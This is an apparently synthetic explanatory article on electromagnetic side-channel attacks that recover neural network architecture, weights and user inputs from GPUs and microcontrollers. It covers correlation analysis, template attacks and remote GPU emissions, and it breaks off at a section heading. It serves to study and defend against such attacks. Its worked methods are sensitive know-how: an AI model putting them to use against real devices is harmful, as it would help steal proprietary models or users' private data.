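# Electromagnetic side-channel attacks that extract neural network structure from GPUs and embedded processors

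## What are electromagnetic side-channel attacks on neural networks?

A chip that runs a neural network emits a weak electromagnetic field that changes with the work the chip is doing. An electromagnetic side-channel attack uses recordings of that field to learn things about the network that its owner meant to keep secret. A *side channel* is any physical by-product of computing, such as timing, power draw or emitted fields, that reveals something about the computation. The attacker needs a way to measure the hardware, but doesn't need a password or a software flaw. Much of the research concerns how close the attacker has to get and how much the measurements reveal. Researchers have tried these attacks on microcontrollers (small, cheap processors that execute instructions mostly one after another), accelerators (chips or circuits built for neural network arithmetic) and graphics processors,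 or GPUs.

A fitness band might classify its wearer's movements with a small neural network stored in a microcontroller's memory. The maker regards the network as a trade secret and has blocked the debugging port and the commands that read out the memory. A buyer can still feed the band movements, see its answers, and record the chip's electromagnetic field during each classification by holding a small antenna over the chip and connecting it to an oscilloscope. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) did this in the laboratory with two microcontrollers, one of a type common in wearables. They first opened the chip package to get a cleaner signal, then recovered the layers of small networks and close approximations of their learned weights.

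An *inference* is one run of a trained network on an input. A *trace* is one recording of a side-channel signal, a list of measurements (samples) taken over time, usually during one inference. On the microcontrollers in *CSI NN*, traces ranged from thousands of samples for a single multiplication to millions for a whole convolutional network.

### Structure, weights and inputs

A small example shows what such an attack can extract. Suppose a network sorts greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels into ten classes. Each of its layers takes a block of numbers and passes a new block to the next layer. The first layer, a convolution, slides a small grid of numbers called a kernel across the image. At every position, it multiplies the kernel's entries by the pixels beneath them and adds the products. A max-pooling layer then shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each small window. In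 the last layer, which is fully connected, each of ten neurons multiplies every remaining value by a separate number and adds the products. The table leaves out the bias terms (one added constant for each kernel and neuron) and the activation function, a simple nonlinear step applied to the sums.

| Layer | Hyperparameters | Output | Weights | Multiplications per inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
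| Convolution | 8 kernels of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 8 × 26 × 26 | 72 | 48,672 |
| Max pooling | 2 × 2 window, stride 2 | 8 × 13 × 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected | 10 neurons | 10 | 13,520 | 13,520 |

The entries in the second column are *hyperparameters*, which are settings the designer chose, such as the size of a kernel or its stride (the number of pixels it moves at each step). The *weights* are the numbers the network learned in training, here the entries of the kernels and the multipliers of the ten neurons. The *structure*, or architecture, is the number, order and types of the layers, together with their hyperparameters. This network's structure can be described in a few lines, but it has 13,592 weights. Two networks with the same structure could have entirely different weights if they were trained on different data.

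Structure and weights belong to whoever built the network, but inputs belong to whoever uses it, so stealing them is more a breach of privacy than a theft of property. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the microcontroller work, describes two cases. In the first, the attacker can feed in known inputs and wants to recover the network. In the second, the attacker already has the network, perhaps because it is public, and wants to recover an input such as a patient's medical record. Success in the second case therefore doesn't show that a model can be stolen.

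Attacks on users' data have become a separate line of research. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) examines what users' interactions with a network on a hardware accelerator reveal. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) covers attacks that target the user's prompt and the reply of a language model running on a local device. The reply is an output, which *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, distinguishes from the input, the architecture and the parameters (the weights and biases).

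Reports often conflate these targets. The 2018 preprint lists the weights among the facts about "neural network architecture" that the attack recovers. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) says that an attack through a processor's shared cache memory recovers both architecture and parameters, but *Cache Telepathy* (2020), which introduced that attack, presents it as a way to obtain the architecture, meaning the hyperparameters. The small network above has about a dozen architectural settings and 13,592 parameters, and recovering the settings requires a different way of reading a trace than recovering the parameters.

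### From smart cards to neural networks

All of the methods come from attacks on cryptographic chips. On 9 June 1998, Paul Kocher told a mailing list of cryptographers about a group of attacks developed at the company Cryptography Research, including simple and differential power analysis (Kocher, 1998, *Differential Power Analysis*). Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published the full account the next year, in a paper also titled *Differential Power Analysis*. They put a small resistor into the supply line of a smart card and recorded the current while the card encrypted data with DES, then a standard cipher. The cipher's sixteen rounds appeared in the trace as sixteen repetitions of one pattern. By the time they wrote the paper, they had extracted keys from almost 50 different products.

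They also pointed to the electromagnetic field around the chip, writing that a simple AM radio could pick up strong signals from many cryptographic devices and that the United States government had long run a classified programme, TEMPEST, to stop secrets from leaking that way. In *Power and Electromagnetic Analysis*, Peeters, Standaert and Quisquater date the first publication of electromagnetic analysis to 2001. Unlike a resistor, a probe can be used without cutting into the supply line, and the attacker can aim it at one part of a chip. In 2002, Chari, Rao and Rohatgi reported in *Template Attacks* that the emissions of certain commercial encryption accelerators could reveal an operation from fifteen feet away.

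Neural networks became a target about fifteen years later. Batina and colleagues recount in their preprint that Hua and colleagues had reverse-engineered the image classifiers AlexNet and SqueezeNet from memory accesses and timing, and that Wei and colleagues had recovered input images from the power draw of an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip with circuits the user can reconfigure. Both attacks relied on features specific to the design they targeted. The microcontroller attack, published in full in August 2019, applied general electromagnetic analysis techniques to ordinary neural network code.

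The same tools work on ciphers and neural networks because both combine an input that the attacker may know with a fixed secret. A cipher mixes a message with a key, and a network multiplies an input by a weight. Networks are easier to attack in that the recovered values don't have to be exact. An error in the fourth decimal place of a weight usually does no harm, whereas a key with a single wrong bit is useless. But networks are much harder to attack in that they have far more secret values to recover. A typical key has 16 or 32 bytes, while even the toy network above has thousands of weights.

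Attackers interpret traces in three ways: simple analysis, profiling and correlation analysis. In lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, Nagpal (2024) classifies attacks by whether the attacker has one trace or many and whether they have profiled the device beforehand. Simple analysis needs only one or a few traces, correlation analysis needs many traces with varying inputs, and profiling can be combined with either.

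### Simple analysis

Simple analysis means reading operations directly from the shape and timing of a trace. The textbook case is RSA, a public-key cipher. A straightforward implementation processes the secret key one bit at a time. It squares a number for every bit, and also multiplies only when the bit is 1. Squaring and multiplying look different in a trace, so an attacker can read the key from the sequence of operations.

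Code for a neural network seldom branches on the network's weights in this way, but it does follow the network's structure, so simple analysis works well for recovering structure. On a processor that performs one multiplication at a time, the convolution in the example, with 48,672 multiplications, would take up about 3.6 times as much of the trace as the fully connected layer, with 13,520. Pooling would look different again because it uses comparisons and no multiplications. With 5 × 5 kernels instead of 3 × 3, the convolution would need 115,200 multiplications, and its part of the trace would be 2.4 times as long. Changing only the weights would leave all these lengths practically unchanged.

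Different layers can produce stretches of nearly the same length, however. A layer with 19 kernels of 3 × 3 needs 115,596 multiplications, within half a percent of the figure for 8 kernels of 5 × 5. To tell the two apart, the attacker has to find finer structure inside the stretch, such as a pattern that repeats 8 or 19 times. Whether that pattern is visible depends on how the code orders its loops, and a processor that computes all the kernels in parallel would not show it.

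Weights usually stay hidden, but some accelerators skip multiplications by zero, so the amount of computation depends on the values being multiplied. Hua and colleagues used this dependence to recover weights.

### Profiling

An attacker who cannot interpret a trace by eye may still recognise it through profiling. The attacker learns what traces known networks produce on a device they control, then matches the victim's trace to them. The idea goes back to Chari and colleagues, who wanted to attack ciphers when an eavesdropper could obtain only a single trace. Their method's one demanding requirement was an identical device that the attacker could program at will.

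Their procedure starts with a list of candidate operations. For each candidate, the attacker makes about a thousand recordings on the practice device and averages them to get the typical signal. The attacker then keeps only the moments when the averages differ clearly between candidates. Unlike earlier attacks, which tried to average noise away, the method of Chari and colleagues also measures it, recording how much the signal fluctuates at each chosen moment and how the fluctuations at different moments are correlated. The average and this description of the noise form a *template* for each candidate. Given one trace from the victim, the attacker computes how probable it would be under each template and picks the best match.

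Experiments on RC4, a cipher then in wide use, showed why the noise model mattered. They used measurements from 42 moments in each step of the key set-up. When the attack treated the noise at those moments as unrelated, it confused similar key bytes, with error rates as high as 35 percent. Modelling the noise jointly made the attack work from a single trace.

For a neural network, the candidates might be layer types, hyperparameter values or entire published architectures. The method works on traces that people can't interpret, which makes it attractive for complicated chips. Because it chooses only among the listed candidates, it returns the nearest match even when the victim runs a design the attacker never recorded. The attacker can avoid this by adding a test for a bad fit, or by identifying the network layer by layer, so that a new design can be recognized as a combination of known layers.

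Testing on a single device may also overstate an attack's accuracy. Choudary and Kuhn (2014), in *Template Attacks on Different Devices*, warn that evaluations often use the same device for practice and for the attack, and so miss problems that appear when the devices differ. Even a second round of measurements on the same device can strongly affect how well the templates work. An accuracy figure for a profiling attack therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the practice and victim chips were separate specimens.

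### Correlation analysis

Extracting weights requires a statistical method. A weight's size barely changes which operations the chip performs, but it changes the bits the chip handles, and each bit has a small effect on the chip's power consumption and electromagnetic field. In correlation analysis, the attacker guesses a secret value, predicts the leakage for each guess, and checks how well the predictions match many measured traces. The predictions come from a *leakage model*, a rule for calculating the expected signal strength from the data being processed.

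Two such rules dominate the field. The *Hamming weight* of a number is the count of 1s in its binary form, so 9, written 1001, has Hamming weight 2. The *Hamming distance* between two numbers is the count of positions at which their bits differ, so going from 9 (1001) to 15 (1111) flips two bits. Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, which gave the method its standard form in 2004, take the distance as the more basic of the two, because a digital circuit draws most of its data-dependent current when bits switch. Their model is

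W = a · H(D ⊕ R) + b

Here W is the measured signal, D is the new value, R is whatever the wires or the register held before, and H(D ⊕ R) is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between D and R. The factor a converts flipped bits into signal strength, and b covers everything unrelated to the data, including noise. If R is zero, the Hamming distance equals the Hamming weight of D. Many microcontrollers reset their data lines to zero before each transfer, so the Hamming weight works well for them. Researchers more often use the Hamming distance for FPGAs and GPUs.

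For example, suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight of 3 by inputs that the attacker knows: 1, 2, 3 and 5. The products are 3, 6, 9 and 15, or 11, 110, 1001 and 1111 in binary, which have 2, 2, 2 and 4 bits set. Assume a perfect measurement, so that the signals in the four traces are exactly proportional to these bit counts. The attacker then calculates the bit counts that each possible weight would have produced with the same inputs.

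| Guess | Products | Bits set | Correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 10 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 15 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 12, 20 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 25 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 30 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 7, 14, 21, 35 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined |

The last column holds Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated. For the guess of 5, the signal averages 2.5, and its four values deviate from that average by −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The prediction averages 2.75, with deviations of −0.75, −0.75, 1.25 and 0.25. Multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding the products gives 0.5. The squared deviations add up to 3 for the signal and 2.75 for the prediction, so the coefficient is 0.5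 divided by the square root of 3 × 2.75, or about 0.17. Because the coefficient ignores scale and offset, the attacker doesn't need to know a or the constant part of b.

The four measurements rule out four of the seven guesses. They cannot test a fifth, the guess of 7, because it predicts the same count for all four inputs, but a further input would test it. The guess of 6 fits as perfectly as the true value, 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits one place to the left without changing how many of them are 1s. More inputs would not separate the two, and 12 and 24 would fit just as well, as long as the products still fit into the register.

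The attacker can instead target a quantity that the shift does change. Suppose the register held the value 1 before each product arrived, and the signal follows the number of flipped bits. The true weight then gives 1, 3, 1 and 3 flips, while a guess of 6 predicts 3, 3, 3 and 5, so its correlation drops to 0.58. Something similar happens in real networks, where a neuron adds its products one by one to a running total. The register goes from z to z + w · x, where w is the next weight and x its input. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a study of GPUs, describes these partial sums as the usual target of weight extraction. The doubling problem returns in a different form with floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. Doubling such a number raises its exponent by one and leaves its digits unchanged. An attacker who has matched only the digits must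 recover the exponent and the sign separately.

Cryptographers had already seen such false matches and called them ghost peaks. Brier and colleagues give an example from DES, where a wrong guess of part of the key correctly predicts one particular bit for 56 of 64 possible inputs. They recommend predicting the entire word the chip handles instead of a single bit, because this uses more of the information in the trace.

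Noise is the other difficulty. In their model, the correlation for the right guess falls to about 0.71 when the noise has the same variance as the data-dependent part of the signal, and to about 0.10 when the noise has a hundred times that variance. Wrong guesses also show some correlation by chance, typically around 1/√N for N traces. At the higher noise level, 100 traces are too few to distinguish the right guess, because chance correlations are also near 0.10. With 1,600 traces, chance correlations fall to about 0.025, a quarter of the correlation for the right guess. The number of traces an attack needs therefore depends heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the informative part of a trace relative to everything else in it, which is why published attacks range from a few hundred traces to many millions.

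The method is computationally feasible because the attacker can test weights one at a time. If each of the 13,592 weights in the small network takes one of 256 values, this requires about 3.5 million guesses, which a laptop can handle. Testing whole networks would require 256 to the power of 13,592 guesses. To test a weight on its own, the attacker must know the inputs to the multiplication that uses it. After the first layer, those inputs are the results of earlier layers, which the attacker can calculate only from weights already recovered. Full recovery of exact weights under realistic conditions remains an open problem, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026).

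An attacker who knows the weights can use the same reasoning in reverse to recover the input. In the small network, the convolution multiplies a pixel in the middle of the image by all 72 kernel weights during one inference. A single trace therefore contains 72 observations of the pixel's unknown value, each with a different known multiplier. In their 2018 preprint, Batina and colleagues used this kind of repetition to recover each input from a single measurement, a technique cryptographers call horizontal analysis.

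### Software side channels and model queries

Two other ways of copying a network have similar names. In a software side channel, the attacker runs a program on the victim's machine and needs no probe. *Cache Telepathy* relies on a shared cache, and *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) covers attacks that read the power counters that Intel processors expose to software. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the model's public interface and reconstructs the model from its answers. The operator can hinder this by limiting the number of queries or making the answers less precise. An electromagnetic attack gets its information from the hardware, so less precise answers do not hide the signal, but a query limit can still slow down an attacker who needs many traces with chosen inputs.

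## How strong are the signals from a GPU and from an embedded chip?

An attacker needs fewer traces, and can record them from farther away, when the hardware emits more strongly. A graphics card under load can use a few hundred watts, and a small microcontroller a few hundredths of a watt. The higher power generally makes a network's structure easier to extract from the graphics card, but its weights are usually easier to extract from the microcontroller because of how the signals arise.

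### From switching transistors to a magnetic field

A digital chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a tiny stretch of wire inside the chip. The charge comes from the power supply, so more switching draws more current. Every current produces a magnetic field that rises and falls with it.

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) shows that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable rises and falls in step with the network's operations. A GPU spreads each operation over many cores that work at the same time, so their demands for current add up. The cores then wait until all of them have finished before starting the next operation, and the current drops sharply.

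For a long straight wire, the strength of the field is

B = μ0 · I / (2πr)

where B is the field in teslas, I the current in amperes, r the distance from the wire in metres, and μ0 a constant, about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose a GPU starts a heavy layer and draws an extra 120 watts through a 12-volt cable. That is a swing of 10 amperes, and 1 cm from the wire it changes the field by 200 microtesla, about four times the strength of the Earth's field. A microcontroller that runs on 3.3 volts and draws an extra 33 milliwatts has a swing of 10 milliamperes, which gives at most 0.2 microtesla at the same distance.

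These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements, and both are on the high side because current that flows to a chip also has to flow back. The return wire usually runs right beside the supply wire, and its field cancels much of the supply wire's field. The table shows this cancellation for the 10-ampere swing when the return wire lies 3 mm behind the supply wire.

| Distance from the nearer wire | Supply wire alone | Supply and return wires |
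|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 200 µT | 46 µT |
| 10 cm | 20 µT | 0.58 µT |
| 1 m | 2 µT | 0.006 µT |

The field of a single long wire is inversely proportional to distance, while the combined field of a wire and its return wire soon falls with the square of distance. Maia and colleagues also give an inverse-square law, which they take from the Biot–Savart law. That law describes the field of each short piece of wire, and adding up the pieces of one long wire gives the formula above. Inverse-square is still the better description of a real cable with a return wire, and it explains why they kept their sensor within millimetres of the cable.

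A power cable carries only the slower changes in a chip's current, because capacitors near the chip supply the fastest bursts and refill more gradually. Differences between one clock cycle and the next hardly reach the cable, so to record them an attacker holds a small coil over the chip. The voltage in the coil depends on how fast the field changes as well as on how strong it is, which makes a microcontroller's small currents easier to detect when they change quickly. In the same wire, a current of 10 milliamperes that oscillates 100 million times a second would produce ten times the coil voltage of a current of 10 amperes that oscillates 10,000 times a second. However, a microcontroller's fast currents run in loops only millimetres across, and the field of such a small loop dies away within a short distance.

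Some of the energy also leaves as radio waves. A wire much shorter than the wavelength is a poor antenna, and for a given current the power it radiates grows with the square of the frequency. One graphics card emits at 1.7 GHz, while a voltage regulator in one desktop computer switches at 315 kHz. The same current in the same short wire would radiate about 29 million times more power at the higher frequency.

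### Near field and far field

Close to a source, in the near field, most of the energy stays around the currents that produce it, and the field weakens rapidly with distance. Farther out, in the far field, the signal travels as a wave whose amplitude is inversely proportional to distance and whose power is inversely proportional to the square of distance.

Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu (2017), in *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals*, measured both near-field and far-field decay on a single device, a small processor built on an FPGA. Their test program switched between two kinds of instruction at a fixed rate, so that any difference between their emissions would appear in the spectrum at that rate. At 215 kHz the wavelength is about 1.4 km, and everything in a room lies in the near field. The magnetic field there fell more slowly than the inverse cube of distance they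 had expected from a small loop of current, so they added an inverse-square term to fit the data. In such a model, doubling the distance cuts the received power by a factor of between 16 and 64. At about 1 GHz and 2.6 GHz, the measurements followed the far-field rule, under which doubling the distance cuts the power by a factor of 4.

The signals were still measurable at about 3 metres, but this isn't the range of an attack on a neural network. The test program repeated the same alternation throughout the measurement. For the 215 kHz signal, the analyser measured a band 1 Hz wide, which takes about a second and excludes nearly all noise. But an inference may take a tenth of a second, and its activity is spread over many frequencies.

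To decide where the far field begins, engineers often use the formula

R = 2D² / λ

where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ the wavelength. Horvath and colleagues applied it to an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. They took the chip's silicon die, 2.5 cm across, as the source and 2.565 GHz as the frequency, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 12 cm. The result is about 1 cm. Their antenna stood 25 cm from the die in some experiments and 100 cm in others, so by this measure all of their recordings were from the far field.

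The formula suits sources that are large relative to the wavelength, such as dish antennas, but this die measures only a fifth of a wavelength. For a source this small, the transition from near to far field depends only on the wavelength and occurs at around λ/2π, here about 2 cm. That correction matters little when the antenna is 25 cm away. A bigger problem is that the die may not be the source, and Horvath and colleagues concede that their boundary may therefore be inaccurate. The circuit board and its wires may also radiate. If a 30 cm card radiated as a whole, the formula would put the boundary at about 1.5 metres, beyond both antenna positions. They did record signals at 1 metre, but it is safer to give the distance in centimetres than to call the measurements "far field".

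### Carriers and amplitude modulation

A layer that runs for a millisecond varies the current at around 1 kHz. The wavelength at that frequency is 300 km, so the variation itself radiates next to nothing. It can still reach a distant antenna if it changes the strength of some other signal that radiates well. AM radio works like this. The station transmits a steady wave, the *carrier*, and the music varies its amplitude. Horvath and colleagues write the signal from a GPU in the same way:

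s(t) = A(t) · cos(2πft + φ)

Here f is the frequency of the carrier, φ its phase, and A(t) the slowly changing amplitude that holds the information.

A computer unintentionally produces many carriers. Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, devised a way to find the ones that respond to a program. They had a desktop computer alternate between reading from main memory and from the small cache on the processor chip, 43,300 times a second. A carrier that depends on memory activity then has two weaker signals, called sidebands, 43.3 kHz above and below it. The researchers repeated the measurement at 43.8 kHz, 44.3 kHz and so on. They could distinguish the program's sidebands from the many local radio stations because only the sidebands shifted when the alternation frequency changed.

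With an antenna 30 cm from the computers, they traced the strongest of these signals to voltage regulators, memory refresh and the memory clock. A voltage regulator connects and disconnects the supply several hundred thousand times a second to reduce its roughly 12 volts to the 1 or 2 volts that chips use. The regulator for the desktop's memory switched at 315 kHz. When the memory drew more current, the regulator kept the supply connected for more of each cycle, which changed the strength of its emission.

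The memory refresh signal, by contrast, is strongest when the memory is idle. Memory chips lose their contents unless the computer rewrites them regularly, so it sends a refresh command every 7.8 microseconds on average. Idle memory receives these commands at even intervals and emits a clear, regular signal. When the memory is busy, other traffic delays the commands, which makes the intervals uneven and weakens the signal. The memory clock is the simplest of the three sources. Its signal gets stronger with more traffic because more current flows in time with the clock.

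Different carriers reveal activity in different parts of a machine. When the program alternated between two activities that both stayed on the processor chip, only the carrier from the regulator that powered the processor's cores changed in response.

These experiments used ordinary computers, and later work looked for the same effects in GPUs. In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) found that the memory of an NVIDIA card emits at one eighth of its data rate. An RTX 2080 running a neural network transfers data at 13,600 MHz, so the signal appears at 1,700 MHz. That part of the spectrum was quiet while the card was idle. When a network started, the card moved to a higher performance level and stayed there, and a cluster of peaks appeared. The amplitude then varied with memory traffic, and different types of layer produced visibly different shapes.

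The signal forms a cluster rather than a single peak because manufacturers deliberately vary the clock's frequency slightly. This technique, called spread-spectrum clocking, spreads the energy over a band of several megahertz, which lowers the peak measured in regulatory tests and helps products meet the legal limits on interference. It also makes eavesdropping harder, because a filter narrow enough to remove the noise also removes part of the signal, while a wider one lets the noise through. But the variation repeats, and an attacker can learn its pattern from a card of the same model. Liang and colleagues aligned the learned pattern with the recording and reversed the variation, which gathered most of the energy back into a band about 0.4 MHz wide.

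In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a 2026 paper on reading GPUs through walls, Xiao, Feng and colleagues describe the signal as a carrier multiplied by the network's memory traffic. To check the role of memory traffic, they logged it inside a GPU during inference. The log and the radio signal rose and fell together, though they differed in the details. The origin of the carrier is less certain. They report that the memory clocks of all five cards they tested run above 6 GHz, which is above their receiver's limit, yet they could detect the same inference wherever they tuned between 5 and 6 GHz. They attribute this to spread-spectrum clocking and abrupt changes in memory traffic, which both spread the energy over a wide band. That is plausible, but detecting a signal at 5 GHz doesn't by itself identify the component that emits it.

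### How a receiver removes the carrier

To record a 2.565 GHz carrier directly, an instrument has to take more than 5 billion samples a second. A software-defined radio, a receiver that shifts a chosen band down to low frequency before digitising it, needs far fewer. It generates its own wave at the carrier's frequency and multiplies the incoming signal by it:

A(t) · cos(2πft + φ) · cos(2πft) = ½ A(t) · cos φ + ½ A(t) · cos(4πft + φ)

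The last term oscillates at twice the carrier's frequency, and a filter removes it. The remaining term is the amplitude A(t) times a constant that depends on the phase. If the two waves are a quarter of a cycle apart, the constant is zero and the signal vanishes. The receiver therefore also multiplies the incoming signal by a sine wave, which leaves −½ A(t) · sin φ after filtering. Squaring both results, adding them and taking the square root gives ½ A(t), whatever the phase.

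With this method, Horvath and colleagues needed only 4 million samples a second. The lower rate captures less detail, because the GPU's core clock ticks about 640 times between samples. Xiao and colleagues recorded 8 million samples a second and averaged them down to 10,000 a second, which leaves about a thousand points for an inference that takes a tenth of a second. That is enough to follow layers, but the averaging hides individual multiplications.

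Taking the amplitude also discards the phase, which can leak information too. *PhaseSCA* (Ayoub, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on unintended emissions that vary in phase. Published attacks on GPUs from a distance have so far relied on amplitude.

### The memory clock and the core clock

A GPU has one clock for its memory and another for its computing cores. Liang and colleagues found that the memory signal was stronger than the core signal, and Horvath and colleagues found that it was much stronger. The likely reason is the wiring. The core clock runs inside the die, through short conductors with return paths close by, while signals between the GPU and its memory chips travel several centimetres across the circuit board. At 1,700 MHz, a quarter of a wavelength is about 4.4 cm, and a conductor of about that length can be an efficient antenna.

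The memory signal is a good source for learning a network's structure, because each layer fetches its weights and inputs and writes its results in a characteristic pattern, and the carrier shows how busy the memory is from moment to moment. The signal is poorly suited to recovering the weights, because correlation analysis needs values that vary with the input, and the weights that travel from memory to the GPU are the same in every inference. Most of the products and partial sums that the analysis targets stay in registers next to the arithmetic circuits and never travel to memory.

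Horvath and colleagues therefore tuned their receiver to the core clock, reasoning that its signal is more likely to pick up traces of the data because the two are physically closer. They add that an attack from farther away would probably need a specialised antenna because this signal is so much weaker.

How much a core clock reveals seems to vary from chip to chip, so an attacker has to measure it. In the ordinary computers that Callan and colleagues tested for *FASE*, the processor's clock signal was weak and did not change measurably with what the processor was doing. On the FPGA processor that Zajic and colleagues measured, the clock signal did change with processor activity. The resulting sidebands had between a hundredth and a thousandth of the carrier's power but were still well above the noise.

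### Comparing a GPU with a microcontroller

Maia and colleagues state that embedded processors emit a weaker signal than GPUs, so attackers need delicate and costly instruments and sometimes have to open the chip's package. This is plausible given the currents involved, but Maia and colleagues did not measure an embedded processor themselves. There seems to be no published experiment that measures a GPU and a microcontroller with the same probe at the same distance. The nearest is *Comparison of electromagnetic side-channel energy available to the attacker* (Callan, Popovic and colleagues, 2015), which applied one method to a laptop, a desktop and an FPGA, but not to a GPU or a microcontroller. Any ranking of GPUs and microcontrollers therefore rests on theory and on separate experiments with different equipment.

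An attacker does not always need to be close to a weak source. Sangodoyin, Werner and colleagues (2020) picked up the program activity of small connected devices and FPGA boards from more than 25 metres away, indoors and with a clear line of sight. They were monitoring the devices' general activity, which requires much less detail than recovering a neural network. Still, the result contradicts the common assumption that a probe must almost touch an embedded chip to pick up its signals.

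An attacker needs the part of the signal that depends on the secret, so total strength is also the wrong measure for some purposes. *A Practical Methodology for Measuring the Side-Channel Signal Available to the Attacker* (Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic, 2014) defines a measure of how much signal is available to someone trying to tell which of two instructions a program executed. A chip can emit strongly and still score low if both instructions produce nearly the same field.

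The same reasoning explains how a GPU's parallel design can expose the layers and hide the weights. Suppose that a chip performs n multiplications at once, and that each adds a fixed amount to the signal plus a small part that depends on the numbers it multiplies. The fixed amounts add up, so their total grows in proportion to n. The data-dependent parts vary, and their variations partly cancel, so their combined variation grows only with the square root of n.

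The RTX 3060 Ti, one of the cards Xiao and colleagues tested, has 4,864 cores. If all of them multiply at once, the fixed part of the signal is 4,864 times that of one core, but the data-dependent variation is only about 70 times as large. This makes the start and end of a layer very clear. Maia and colleagues observed both effects at the power cable. The signal there depended on the kind of operation and not on the values, and it grew stronger when they gave the network more images at once, because more cores had work to do. Once every core was busy, more images only made the signal longer.

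Parallel cores make it harder for an attacker to recover a single weight. If each core uses a different weight, only one of the 4,864 data-dependent parts of the signal matches the attacker's prediction, and the rest act as noise. Even with a perfect instrument, the correct guess would then have a correlation of at most 1/√4864, or about 0.014. Chance correlations are around 1/√N, where N is the number of traces, so the attacker needs about 78,000 traces for the correct guess to exceed them by a factor of four. A chip that does one multiplication at a time doesn't have this source of noise.

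The cores of a GPU often share weights, which helps the attacker. When 16 cores multiply the same weight by 16 different known inputs, the attacker can predict the sum of their signals. The correlation becomes √(16/4864), or about 0.057, and the number of traces needed falls to about 4,900. Horvath and colleagues used this kind of sharing to extract weights from an edge GPU, a small GPU built into a device used in the field. Real attacks need many more traces, because this calculation leaves out noise from the instrument and the rest of the chip.

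Moving the probe closer also reduces the noise. The field of a small current loop falls with the cube of distance, so a loop 1 mm from the probe produces 125 times the field of an equal loop 5 mm away. A tiny probe over one group of cores therefore records mostly that group. An antenna across the room receives signals from the whole card and cannot separate its parts in this way. Distance therefore hinders extracting the weights more than extracting the structure.

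A microcontroller, by contrast, emits a faint total signal, and the attacker may have to place a probe directly on the chip to record it. But each multiplication appears at its own point in the trace, with little other activity at that moment to obscure it.

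## What can be read from a microcontroller?

On the simplest microcontrollers, a person can count the neurons of a small network by looking at a single trace. Batina and colleagues showed this in *CSI NN*, the first electromagnetic attack on a neural network, and also worked out the activation functions and weights. They developed the method on the ATmega328P, an 8-bit chip that gives unusually clean measurements, then moved to a Cortex-M3, a 32-bit ARM processor, running at 84 MHz. The Cortex-M3's signals are noisier, and it starts each instruction before finishing the last.

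The researchers opened the package of the 8-bit chip and describe the set-up for the Cortex-M3 as similar. They argue that better antennas would make the attack work through a closed package, but they did not try this.

The attack works with random inputs as long as the attacker knows them. The software has no protection against side channels, and start and stop signals mark each computation in the recording. A commercial product might not provide these signals.

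### Counting neurons and timing activation functions

Batina and colleagues first attacked multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of fully connected layers. For each neuron, the chip performs a series of multiplications and then computes the activation function, and the two look completely different in the trace. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of six neurons therefore produced six blocks that were easy to count. The researchers could also count the neurons in networks with two and three hidden layers.

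The length of a block also shows how many values a neuron receives, because the neuron does one multiplication for each. In the trace of a larger network, with hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons, a block of 20 multiplications recurred 50 times, which fits a layer of 50 neurons fed by a layer of 20. But block lengths can't distinguish two layers that receive the same number of values, and the boundaries between layers left only faint marks in the trace. Batina and colleagues had little confidence in those marks and determined the boundaries later, with the help of the weights.

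The running time identifies the activation function. They timed 2,000 runs of each of four common functions, with inputs between −2 and 2.

| Activation function | Shortest (µs) | Mean (µs) | Longest (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Tanh | 51.9 | 184.9 | 210.7 |
| Sigmoid | 152.2 | 189.1 | 222.1 |
| Softmax | 724.4 | 813.7 | 877.2 |

ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, so it runs about thirty times faster than sigmoid. Sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, which takes an exponential and a division. Softmax turns the last layer's values into probabilities and takes longer with more output neurons. Tanh and sigmoid are harder to tell apart, because a single run of 190 microseconds could be either. The attacker has to plot running time against the function's input and compare the shapes, since tanh treats positive and negative inputs more symmetrically.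 This requires knowing the input, so the full attack recovers a layer's weights before identifying its activation function.

Timing attacks fail if a programmer makes the activation functions take equally long to run. In *Simple Electromagnetic Analysis Against Activation Functions of Deep Neural Networks*, Takatoi, Sugawara and colleagues (2020) repeated the timing attack and then tried reading the shape of the electromagnetic trace. Operations such as exponentials and divisions leave distinct patterns in the trace, which they argue could identify a function even when its running time never varies. Their follow-up paper, *The Limits of SEMA on Distinguishing Similar Activation Functions* (2022), added four more functions to the timing test and examined how well simple electromagnetic analysis (SEMA) distinguishes closely similar functions.

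### Weights and layer boundaries

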